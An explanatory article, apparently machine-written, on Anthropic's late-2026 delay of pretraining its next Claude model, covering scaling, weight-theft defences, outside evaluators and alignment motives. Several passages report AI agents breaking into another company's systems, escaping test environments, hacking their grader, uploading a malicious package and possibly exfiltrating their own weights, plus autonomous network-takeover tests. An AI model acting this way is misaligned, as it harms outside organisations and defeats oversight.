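# Anthropic's delay of pretraining for its next frontier Claude model to January 2027

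## What is pretraining, and what had happened before Anthropic delayed it?

Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, makes Claude, a family of AI models that people use for writing, programming and research. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability that any developer has reached. Pretraining is the largest stage of a model's training, and the Associated Press article *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes it as "the initial training stage". *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the Claude models already on sale remain available. The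 delay affects a more powerful generation that nobody outside the company can use yet.

Amodei began as a biologist, moved to AI in 2014, and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, describes the founding idea as a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company can pull its rivals towards better practice. For example, Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in it. He also grants that the idea works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. So even on his own theory, a delay weakens Anthropic's influence by reducing its lead.

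### From small experiments to general release

A model like Claude is a very large mathematical function. Its weights are the numbers that determine what the function does, and training is the process that sets them. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer's permission or safeguards.

Work on a new generation starts with small models. Researchers need to choose a mixture of data, an internal design and many training settings, and comparing the options at full size would be too expensive. Instead, they train many small models and measure how the error falls as computing power increases. Over wide ranges, the results lie close to a smooth curve, roughly L = E + a/C^b, where L is the average prediction error, C is the computing power, and E, a and b are constants fitted to the small runs. Such relations are called scaling laws. Developers use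 them to estimate from small runs what a run hundreds of times larger would achieve. Because b is small, each further drop in error requires multiplying the computing power.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that scaling laws have more than a decade of evidence behind them and predict an exponential rise in general cognitive capabilities. This claim goes beyond what the scaling curve supports, because the curve describes prediction error and doesn't show how error translates into useful or dangerous skills. At the end of this stage, the developer has a training recipe and a forecast but has not yet trained the large model.

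Pretraining then begins, with the weights set to random numbers. The developer feeds in an enormous body of text and other data, cut into short pieces, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next, so it is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. After each batch, an algorithm shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and the cycle repeats over trillions of pieces. To predict text well, the model has to learn grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning.

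Pretraining produces a base model, a set of weights that contains most of the finished model's knowledge but has no settled way of behaving. The base model continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may write an answer or five more questions in the same style.

A large run occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Developers regularly save copies of the weights, so a stopped run can resume from the last copy with little lost work. But the chips cost money even when idle, and everything that was to follow the run is delayed too. Redoing a run is worse than pausing it. The final weights depend on every update in sequence, so engineers cannot remove a mistake the way a programmer deletes a faulty line. If something went wrong halfway through, they have to return to a copy from before the error and repeat all the training since. If the data was faulty from the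 first day, they may have to start again or try to patch the behaviour later. Post-training done on the abandoned weights does not carry over cleanly either. Holding back is therefore least expensive and disruptive in the weeks before a run begins, when the developer can still change the recipe and give the chips other work.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or software that checks whether a program runs. Much of the work on alignment, which aims to make a model behave as its developers and users intend, happens during post-training. This work is difficult because a score only approximates what they intend,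 so a model can find ways to score well that nobody wanted.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 30 writers with senior scientific advisers, improvements in capability come increasingly from post-training. A developer that delays pretraining can therefore keep improving its existing models. Rojas describes pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) as the work of the teams at Anthropic that advance the frontier.

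After post-training, the developer has a candidate for release and must test what it can do and how it behaves. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for signs of deception or disobedience. They also try to break the safeguards, including misuse classifiers, which are separate systems that detect and block harmful requests or answers. The evidence from these tests is often incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, which weakens any conclusion drawn from good behaviour in a test.

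Internal deployment means that the developer's own staff and systems use the model, before or without a public release. This gives the company a working tool and lets it learn how the model behaves on real tasks over long periods. It may also speed up the company's research well before any customer has seen the model. Amodei wrote that AI models were writing most of the code at the major AI companies by June 2026, so each new model can help build the next. Using AI models to build more capable successors is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). "Full" RSI would mean doing this without humans in the loop.

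General release makes the model available to ordinary customers. The weights of a closed model like Claude stay on servers the developer controls, and customers send requests to those servers. The developer now earns revenue from the model and learns how millions of people use it, including in ways the testers had not thought of. In practice the stages overlap. Testing begins on early versions, post-training resumes after problems turn up, and staff may use a model while others are still examining it. But pretraining comes first, so a hold on it takes effect months before there is a product to withhold.

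### From January to November 2026

In January 2026, Amodei described AI as an existential risk but still thought that slowing or stopping its development was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asked for regulation modeled on aviation safety. Outside testers would examine powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the deployment of a model that failed, and developers would also have to protect their models' weights. These rules would mostly apply to models that already existed. Amodei acknowledged that stricter rules might become necessary, perhaps soon, but thought it was too early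 to write them.

That month Anthropic also filed draft paperwork for a share offering and released Claude Fable 5, which The Decoder describes as the first public model in the Mythos class. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in that class, had convinced Amodei that frontier models posed very real risks to cybersecurity.

By September, Amodei had changed his mind about speed, and on September 12 he published an essay that called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Public pressure was at a peak that week; on September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned from Anthropic with a post that drew more than 170 million views (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

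Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for the delay. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. He writes that this was the main reason AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and that, left unchecked, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is an incident in July, when a group of AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. The economic damage was small, but Amodei argues that more capable agents that were just as badly aligned could do catastrophic harm. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

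The two reasons support each other. Slower improvement gives developers time to find and repair a fault like the one at OpenAI before it becomes dangerous, whereas if models improve fast, the same fault may come back in a much stronger system. But the six to 12 months reflect Amodei's own worry about the future, and not everyone shared his reading of the incident. Choe (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* that some researchers objected to calling the agents "rogue" when they were pursuing a goal that humans had set. That objection is partly about wording, since agents that attack outsiders to do well on a test are dangerous whatever they are called.

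Calls for a pause go back to 2023, but Amodei thinks they made little sense then. He always asked, "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models show the faults that researchers need to understand. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

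He calls the policy "pacing", which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. His plan has three steps, which he says companies and governments do not have to take strictly in order.

The first step is embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei points to banking, where supervisors sometimes work among the staff. He committed Anthropic to this step immediately, with desks, access badges and company laptops for the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for his company that day. Evaluators alone do not slow AI development. Amodei starts with them because they make other promises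 checkable. This is a good reason, since a rival cannot easily see when a laboratory starts a training run or what it does with a model internally.

Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". But competitors that agree to hold back a product may break antitrust rules. Choe reported that Amodei wanted the US government to consider waivers that would let the companies coordinate.

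The last step is international. Amodei's later summary describes it as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", which limit the American technology China may buy. The September essay ranks possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be more difficult, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. He also answered his own objection from January, arguing that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic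 advantage. He left open the difficulties of getting China to agree and of verifying an agreement.

Puel saw the essay as the first case of an AI laboratory committing on its own to measures of this kind, though modest ones. They were modest in that Anthropic agreed in September to let outsiders watch, but did not commit to delaying the training of any model.

Parts of the plan moved forward during the autumn. Amodei notes that the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, that embedded evaluators began work at Anthropic, and that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. On November 5, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that assesses AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after the largest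 initial public offering on record.

The next pretraining run was also to begin in November. On November 30 Amodei published the second essay, in which he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the delay, in which Amodei described the decision only as recent. He wrote that Anthropic's security and alignment had not yet reached the level the company now wanted before it trained the next generation.

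## What exactly did Anthropic announce on November 30, 2026?

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei gave only the months, so the exact length of the delay is unknown. A delay of exactly six weeks would end in January only if the planned start was November 20 or later. If the planned start was November 1, the delay would be almost nine weeks with a January 1 start and thirteen weeks with a January 31 start. Because the essay came out on November 30, some of the delay had probably passed before the public heard of it.

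It is also unclear whether Anthropic delayed one training run or several. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) refers to a single next model, while *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) refers to a next generation of models. The difference could matter because recent generations of Claude have come in several versions, such as Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

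Amodei wrote that Anthropic will extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic itself will judge whether it has made enough progress. Amodei did not say which attacks the security must withstand or how much the alignment must improve, and he gave no standard that outsiders could check, such as a list of repairs to complete or a score to reach on a named test. Anthropic could therefore start in January after modest progress or wait until spring, and either would be consistent with what he wrote.

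Amodei was firmer about the motive, writing that Anthropic acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and that neither an incident nor "a credible concern that such an incident had occurred" lay behind the decision. Claude models had been involved in earlier security incidents. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, recalls that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which Python programmers download code. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, notes that over the summer models from Anthropic and several other companies escaped their internal test environments. These events may well have shaped Amodei's idea of what a higher standard should be, but he denied only that Anthropic stopped because it had found, or suspected, a new theft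 or escape.

OpenAI's delay in September had a different cause. It put off training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

### What continues, and what Amodei left out

In a footnote that Rojas quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had not paused its smaller-scale internal research and development, which would let it "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". Anthropic can continue the small experiments that come before a large run through December, and use any resulting improvements in data or design in January. The large run would then get more out of the same chips. So by Amodei's account, the finished model should be late by less than the full delay, unless Anthropic extends the hold.

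He gave no figure for how much time the company would recover. The reported terms also don't include a threshold, in computing power or anything else, that separates smaller-scale runs from those that have to wait. This seems like a real gap, because a developer can learn a lot about its next model by training one a tenth of the size.

By Rojas's list, customers keep Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the last two released only on November 9.

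Amodei disclosed very little about the delayed model and did not give its name, size or launch date. Without its size or the planned length of the pretraining run, nobody outside Anthropic can work out when the model would have been ready under the old schedule, so its eventual release date won't show how late it is.

### The staff transfers

In recent months Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and security work, "for the indefinite future" in Rojas's summary. It is now moving more than 100 others into alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Constantin reports that the second group includes several of the most senior capabilities leads, who direct the work of making models more capable.

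The transfers could slow work that the pretraining delay does not affect. Post-training of the existing models may slow down with fewer people in reinforcement learning, and the work of making those models cheap and fast to run may slow down with fewer people in inference. The transfers may also last longer than the delay, since the first group moved with no return date and Anthropic can start a training run without calling everyone back.

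How much this matters depends on the size of the teams people are leaving, which the reports do not give. If about 150 people leave teams that total 500, those teams lose about 30% of their staff. If the total is 2,000, they lose about 8%. Headcount is also a poorer measure of research effort than it used to be, because the researchers who stay can hand more of the work to AI models. Senior leads may be harder to replace, because they decide which experiments are worth running, and a team can't make up for losing that judgement just by running more experiments.

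Amodei wrote that the delay had already helped the company put more people on security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

### A training delay and a separate release pause

Some reporters described the announcement inaccurately. Johnson wrote that Anthropic was "pausing the release of its latest AI model" and that its researchers would have six more weeks to strengthen that model's safeguards, which combines three measures that apply at different stages. The six-week delay applies to pretraining a model that does not exist yet. The release pause keeps new frontier models from ordinary customers until Anthropic has better misuse classifiers, and Amodei did not say how many weeks it would last. Separately, Anthropic held one frontier model back from full internal deployment while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and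 controls. Johnson quotes the essay's sentences about the release pause and the internal limit, and those sentences don't mention six weeks.

Other headlines could cause the same confusion. CNN's headline, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), is accurate, but anyone who read it beside a headline about six weeks would naturally think both described the same pause. Gangwar's headline was about a delay of the "next Claude model", which many customers would take to mean a delayed launch, although the article's description specifies pretraining. Ortutay and Lotz both tied the delay to training.

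Anthropic hopes to begin pretraining the model in January, with post-training and testing still to follow. Someone who confuses this delay with the release pause might think the model is already finished and could reach customers after New Year. The next Claude model customers see may well be a different one. Amodei wrote that the release pause pushed back some launches, and a model close to launch has already been through pretraining.

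The table sets out the measures as they stood on the day of the essay.

| Measure | Length | Status on November 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Later start of pretraining for the next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January; longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress | Under way |
| Pause in the general release of new frontier models | Until misuse classifiers improve | Under way |
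| Limit on the internal deployment of one frontier model | Not stated | Apparently done |
| Wait before a newly trained frontier model helps with research on more capable ones | 14 days, possibly longer in future | Trial |
| Transfer of dozens of technical staff | Indefinite | Done |
| Transfer of more than 100 other technical staff | Not stated | Under way |

All of these are voluntary, and they are closer to experiments than to permanent commitments. Amodei describes the company's actions as "first steps towards voluntarily following this framework", meaning the legislation he proposes in the same essay, and as "steps which we hope to formalize over time". He called the 14-day wait an experiment. It is reasonable to try out rules that no company has much experience with before making them binding. But Anthropic can shorten or drop any of them until it formalizes them, so they are only weak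 evidence of how it will treat the model after next.

### Who could confirm the delay?

To confirm the delay, an outsider would have to verify that Anthropic had planned a large run for November and that it started no such run before January. Planning documents and chip reservations from before the decision could establish the original date, and continuing access to the training systems would show whether a run had started.

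The reason for the delay would be harder to check. Large runs can be delayed for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or data that needs more cleaning, and a company gives up very little by postponing a run that was going to be late anyway. None of the reports suggests that this happened at Anthropic, but only someone who knows the internal schedule could rule it out.

The embedded evaluators are the obvious candidates to check the delay, because their access is close to what a check would need. Johnson names METR, SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture as three organizations with "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026), such access lets evaluators observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and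 speak directly to employees.

The arrangements are still new. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings, and no settled way to fund them. According to the announcement, Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead Accenture's work of evaluating models, red-teaming them (attacking them to find weaknesses), assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards, none of which requires access to a training schedule.

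METR seems better placed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

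Accounts of METR's freedom to publish differ in emphasis. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, whereas EconoTimes stresses that the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Both can be true. In its October update, Anthropic gave information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material it may withhold from the public, and the start date of a frontier run could easily qualify. If so, METR could probably say whether Anthropic had kept to its new schedule, but it might not be able to publish the documents that prove it.

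Independence is another difficulty. Anthropic says in its update that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. The Accenture partnership is harder to judge than share ownership, because Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation, and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Accenture's findings could still be right, but confirmation from METR would probably persuade more people.

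Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, also said of the October arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July, is in early discussions with Anthropic about evaluation work. Repeatable tests are useful for checking a model's behaviour, since another team can rerun them and compare the results, but they are much less useful for checking a past schedule. For that, the public would have to rely on what the evaluators had seen and were willing to disclose.

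No evaluator appears to have confirmed the change of schedule so far. Ortutay, Lotz, Johnson and The Straits Times all attribute the delay to Amodei, and none quotes an evaluator who had seen the November plan or mentions an earlier public record of it. METR's November 5 estimate of Anthropic's speed-up addressed a different question, but it shows that METR can obtain internal data, interview staff and publish a conclusion that is awkward for a company whose chief executive wants slower progress.

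Amodei wants the law to give evaluators this job at every frontier company. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his proposal that they assess a company's safety practices and risk controls and "verify that they operate as described". Until such a law exists, outsiders' best reason to believe the dates may be that Anthropic is now a listed company, and American securities law makes it risky for its chief executive to mislead investors about something this important to the business. An invented delay is therefore unlikely. Securities law gives much less assurance about how large the "smaller-scale" runs will get before January, because Amodei never said how small they had to be.

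## Why delay training in order to protect a model from theft?

Anthropic's share prospectus disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against theft of the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), published on November 19. This is probably the delay that Amodei described in his essay eleven days later, since the length and purpose both match. It could also be an earlier one, because EconoTimes gives no dates for it and doesn't mention alignment, the other purpose Amodei named. If it is the same delay, Anthropic thought theft was the part of the explanation that its shareholders needed to know.

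### What a thief would gain

While Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, the company can block dangerous requests, close accounts, search its records for signs of misuse, or withdraw the model. None of these controls apply to a copy that a thief runs on other machines. The copy would keep some of the caution that post-training built into the weights, but further training can remove much of it for a tiny fraction of what pretraining cost. Anthropic could not recall the copy and might not even know it existed.

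Running a model also costs far less than building one. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, observed that users of models with openly published weights pay only for the computing power to run them, and the same would be true of a stolen model. The largest models still need a lot of chips, so a lone criminal would struggle to do much with stolen frontier weights, but a government or a large company could run thousands of copies. Amodei's main fear in that post is that an authoritarian state will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. A state that stole a model's weights would not have to build that model itself.

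The gain also depends on how capable the freely available models are. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones at attacking a simulated network, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Stolen weights would therefore give someone without a frontier model perhaps half a year's head start, which would shrink as open models caught up. That limits the harm, but half a year matters a good deal if the model can find flaws in software faster than the software's owners can repair them.

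A model can also be copied by distillation, in which someone sends it huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert, industrial-scale campaigns, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts, and estimates that new defences have cut the data these campaigns collect by around 90 to 99 percent. Distillation produces only an imitation, and outsiders can't use it on a model that only Anthropic's staff can reach. Stealing the weights yields the model itself, even before release. If the new defences hold up, theft becomes more attractive to anyone who relied on distillation.

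### How the weights could get out

An outside intruder has to get into the company's network and then reach the machines that hold the weights, but some researchers and engineers already have access because their work requires it. One of them might sell a copy or give in to pressure from a foreign government. Defences against intruders do little to stop someone with authorised access, so companies limit how many people can use the weights and require a second person to approve sensitive actions.

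Attackers can also get in through an AI developer's suppliers. Developers train their models using chips, cloud services and many software packages that other people wrote, and an attacker who corrupts one popular package can get inside every company that installs it. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to the public Python library was this type of attack.

An AI system could also steal the weights itself. Models that write a company's code and run its experiments need access to its internal systems, and a badly aligned one could copy its own weights to an outside machine or weaken a defence on someone else's behalf. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) attributes the summer's break-ins by Claude models partly to "a failure of operational security". The models broke into other organizations' systems during tests for which Anthropic or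 its testers had deliberately switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, but the same skills would also be useful against Anthropic's own network.

### Why the security has to come before the run

Before pretraining begins, a new cluster (a large group of connected chips) holds code and data that a rival might want, but no trained weights. Once the run starts, the chips' memory and regularly saved copies contain the weights, so a thief could steal them from the first days.

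Copies of a model taken early in training are poor, but they improve quickly as training continues. On the scaling curve L = E + a/C^b, where L is the error and C is the computing power used, more training can reduce only the a/C^b part. If b is 0.05, say, halving the computing power multiplies that part by 2^0.05, an increase of only about 3.5%. The curve describes completed runs, and a copy from the middle of a run is somewhat worse than a completed model trained with the same computing power. Still, a thief with enough chips could continue the training. A theft halfway through could therefore do nearly as much damage as one at the end, and an intruder who got in during the first week could wait for better weights.

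Engineers can make some security changes during a run, such as withdrawing one person's access, but others are much harder. The chips work in step and constantly exchange results, so engineers can't easily take a large part of the cluster offline to replace its software while the rest keeps training. To separate the cluster from the company's other networks, they would probably have to stop the run and test everything again. A run can cost many millions of dollars, according to the prospectus, so managers would be tempted to put off this work until the run was over. By then, vulnerable copies of the model would have existed for months, and improving security wouldn't recover any that had already been stolen.

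The delay does less to protect Anthropic's existing models. The weights of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are also worth stealing, and they have to be protected while the company is still improving its defences. Anthropic could have trained the next model on schedule while doing the security work, and accepted some extra weeks of exposure. Whether it was right to delay depends on how much stronger its defences will be in January.

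### What Anthropic has done

Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, lists three kinds of security work: training and running sensitive models on highly restricted computing clusters, searching for vulnerabilities, and replacing outside software with software Anthropic builds itself.

The restricted clusters address theft most directly. A company can restrict a cluster by letting fewer people and programs into it and by limiting how much data can leave. Limiting outgoing data works well for weights because they are so large. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy it in under six hours. If the whole cluster could send out only one megabyte a second, copying would take 23 days, giving defenders far more time to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that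 it had begun to limit outgoing data where it kept its weights. The reports on the new clusters don't explain how they differ from the older arrangements or which models count as sensitive.

These restrictions suit a model in training better than one in commercial use. To serve a popular model to millions of people, the company must keep copies of the weights on many machines and let a lot of data out. Restrictions also slow down the company's own researchers, who may need approval for work they used to do freely.

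The search for vulnerabilities mainly hinders intruders, who often need to exploit several flaws in a row to get from an ordinary employee's account to something valuable. Anthropic reports fixing more than 18,000 issues, which shows a lot of effort but is weak evidence about how safe the weights are, because an issue could be anything from an outdated program on an unimportant machine to an open path to the weights. AISI spent two weeks using AI models to look for faults in a test version of its own research platform. It found several real problems, but one would have let an attacker impersonate other users, and fixing it could easily be worth more than fixing a thousand trivial faults.

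The count also doesn't show how many issues remain. A second, independent search would help estimate that number. If another team examined the systems as they were before the repairs and found 1,000 issues, 900 of which were among the 18,000, the first search would have caught about 90% of the issues. That implies a total of about 20,000, with 2,000 left to fix. If only 300 of the 1,000 were on the list, the total would be nearer 60,000. Even this method would miss flaws that both teams found hard to see, and those may be the ones that a skilled attacker would use. New code also brings new flaws, so the number left in January will depend on the code that Anthropic's staff and models write before then.

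Anthropic might want to build more software in-house to reduce the danger from suppliers, because many known flaws in open-source software have no confirmed repair. Its programme for reporting flaws had listed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and confirmed repairs for 629 of them, or about one in eight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The maintainers may have repaired others without confirmation. But a company that uses such packages has to wait for other people to fix them, make the repairs itself, or stop using them. Starting in January, Anthropic also plans to give maintainers 30 days to work on serious flaws before the technical details become public, which could be uncomfortably short for companies that depend on slower projects.

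In-house software carries its own risks, because only Anthropic's staff and models would examine it, whereas many outsiders examine a popular open-source package. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) that Anthropic is using Claude to speed up this work. That makes it feasible to replace a lot of software quickly. It also means that the next model's security will depend partly on code written by the current one, so a careless or badly aligned Claude could introduce weaknesses that Anthropic would then have to find. New software also wouldn't fix a fault in the chips themselves.

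### Which attackers could Anthropic keep out?

A published security level would be more informative than a count, because readers would know which attackers the company expects to stop. The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, proposed a five-level scale for AI developers in 2024. A company at the first level can stop amateurs, and one at the second can stop professionals who look for easy targets. The third level covers criminal syndicates and insiders. The fourth covers routine operations by the world's leading cyber powers, and the fifth covers their top-priority operations.

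Anthropic put its own standard, ASL-3, into force in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. It aims to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most other thieves from outside the company. It does not cover sophisticated insiders or state-backed programmes that specifically target the company. ASL-3 corresponds roughly to RAND's third level, except that RAND's level includes those insiders.

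Reports of the November announcement don't place the new measures on either scale, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is filling gaps at its existing level or trying to reach the next one. This matters because Amodei most fears theft by a state, and only RAND's top two levels are meant to defend against states that have chosen their target. Slower research and better protection against criminals would still be useful, but they wouldn't address the threat of theft by such a state.

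Cheap, capable AI also makes such scales harder to use. RAND's levels depend on skill being scarce, so that only a few organizations can mount the harder attacks. If an ordinary criminal can rent or download that skill, a company may need to meet a higher level to keep out the same people as before.

### The evidence from the UK's test

The day after Amodei's essay, AISI published its strongest evidence yet that this is happening. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network called Zero Energy without human help. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier AISI simulation of a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

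GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

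Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of how the model performs against this one network. If its true success rate there were below 78%, it would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of such a streak. But all 12 runs attacked the same target, so they are much weaker evidence of how the model would do against a different company.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, the simulation had no security team watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing safeguards matter least here, since a thief using an open or stolen model wouldn't face any. The lack of a security team matters a great deal, because someone who steals weights has to move an enormous file past people and systems looking for exactly this. The test didn't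 measure whether a model could do that.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also suggests some limits. In tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". The most demanding attacks may still need human experts, though Irregular's figures don't cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

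### Is six weeks long enough?

Six weeks is very little time for major security work. Constantin reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy was a simulation, with no customers to serve and no researchers asking for exceptions. Anthropic's systems are surely much larger, and the company has to keep them running while it changes them. The outcome of those five months was also discouraging, as Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that his team had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

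Anthropic had been moving staff into security for months, and the restricted clusters were already in place when the essay appeared. The objection would be decisive if the company had instead started from nothing in November. The extra weeks may be enough to finish work that was well under way, especially with AI models doing much of the searching and rewriting. They are unlikely to be enough to let Anthropic keep out a determined state, because that would probably require changes to hardware, buildings and the vetting of staff.

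The defences in place in January will also have to withstand later attacks. If open models stay about seven months behind, then by about June 2027 anyone will be able to download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skills and run it without safeguards. Anthropic's new model might be only a few months old by then, and still well ahead of any model a thief could get for free.

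## What alignment work was the delay meant to make time for?

爱范儿 lists three pieces of alignment work from Amodei's essay. Anthropic is cleaning up its reinforcement learning environments and its pretraining data. It has also begun to assess the alignment and monitorability of major new algorithms before using them to train models. Monitorability is how easily people or other software can tell what a model is doing and why. 凤凰网's *Anthropic推迟下一代AI模型训练至明年1月 呼吁立法限制AI自我进化* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's coverage, also reports the first two.

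All three concern how Anthropic trains a model, not how it supervises the model afterwards. Amodei wrote in the same essay that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "how carefully it is trained". Several incidents in 2026 had given concrete reasons for that worry.

### The escapes of 2026

The most serious incident was in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. METR published an investigation of it on August 26. Amodei, who cites the investigation, wrote in September that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task without being asked to. The agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and he called them a "fanatically devoted collective". They also tried to hack the grader that scored them.

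The attack on the grader points to a problem in training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its score, and these agents pursued the score itself. This is consistent with the objection that the agents were pursuing a goal humans had set, because the problem was what they would do to reach it.

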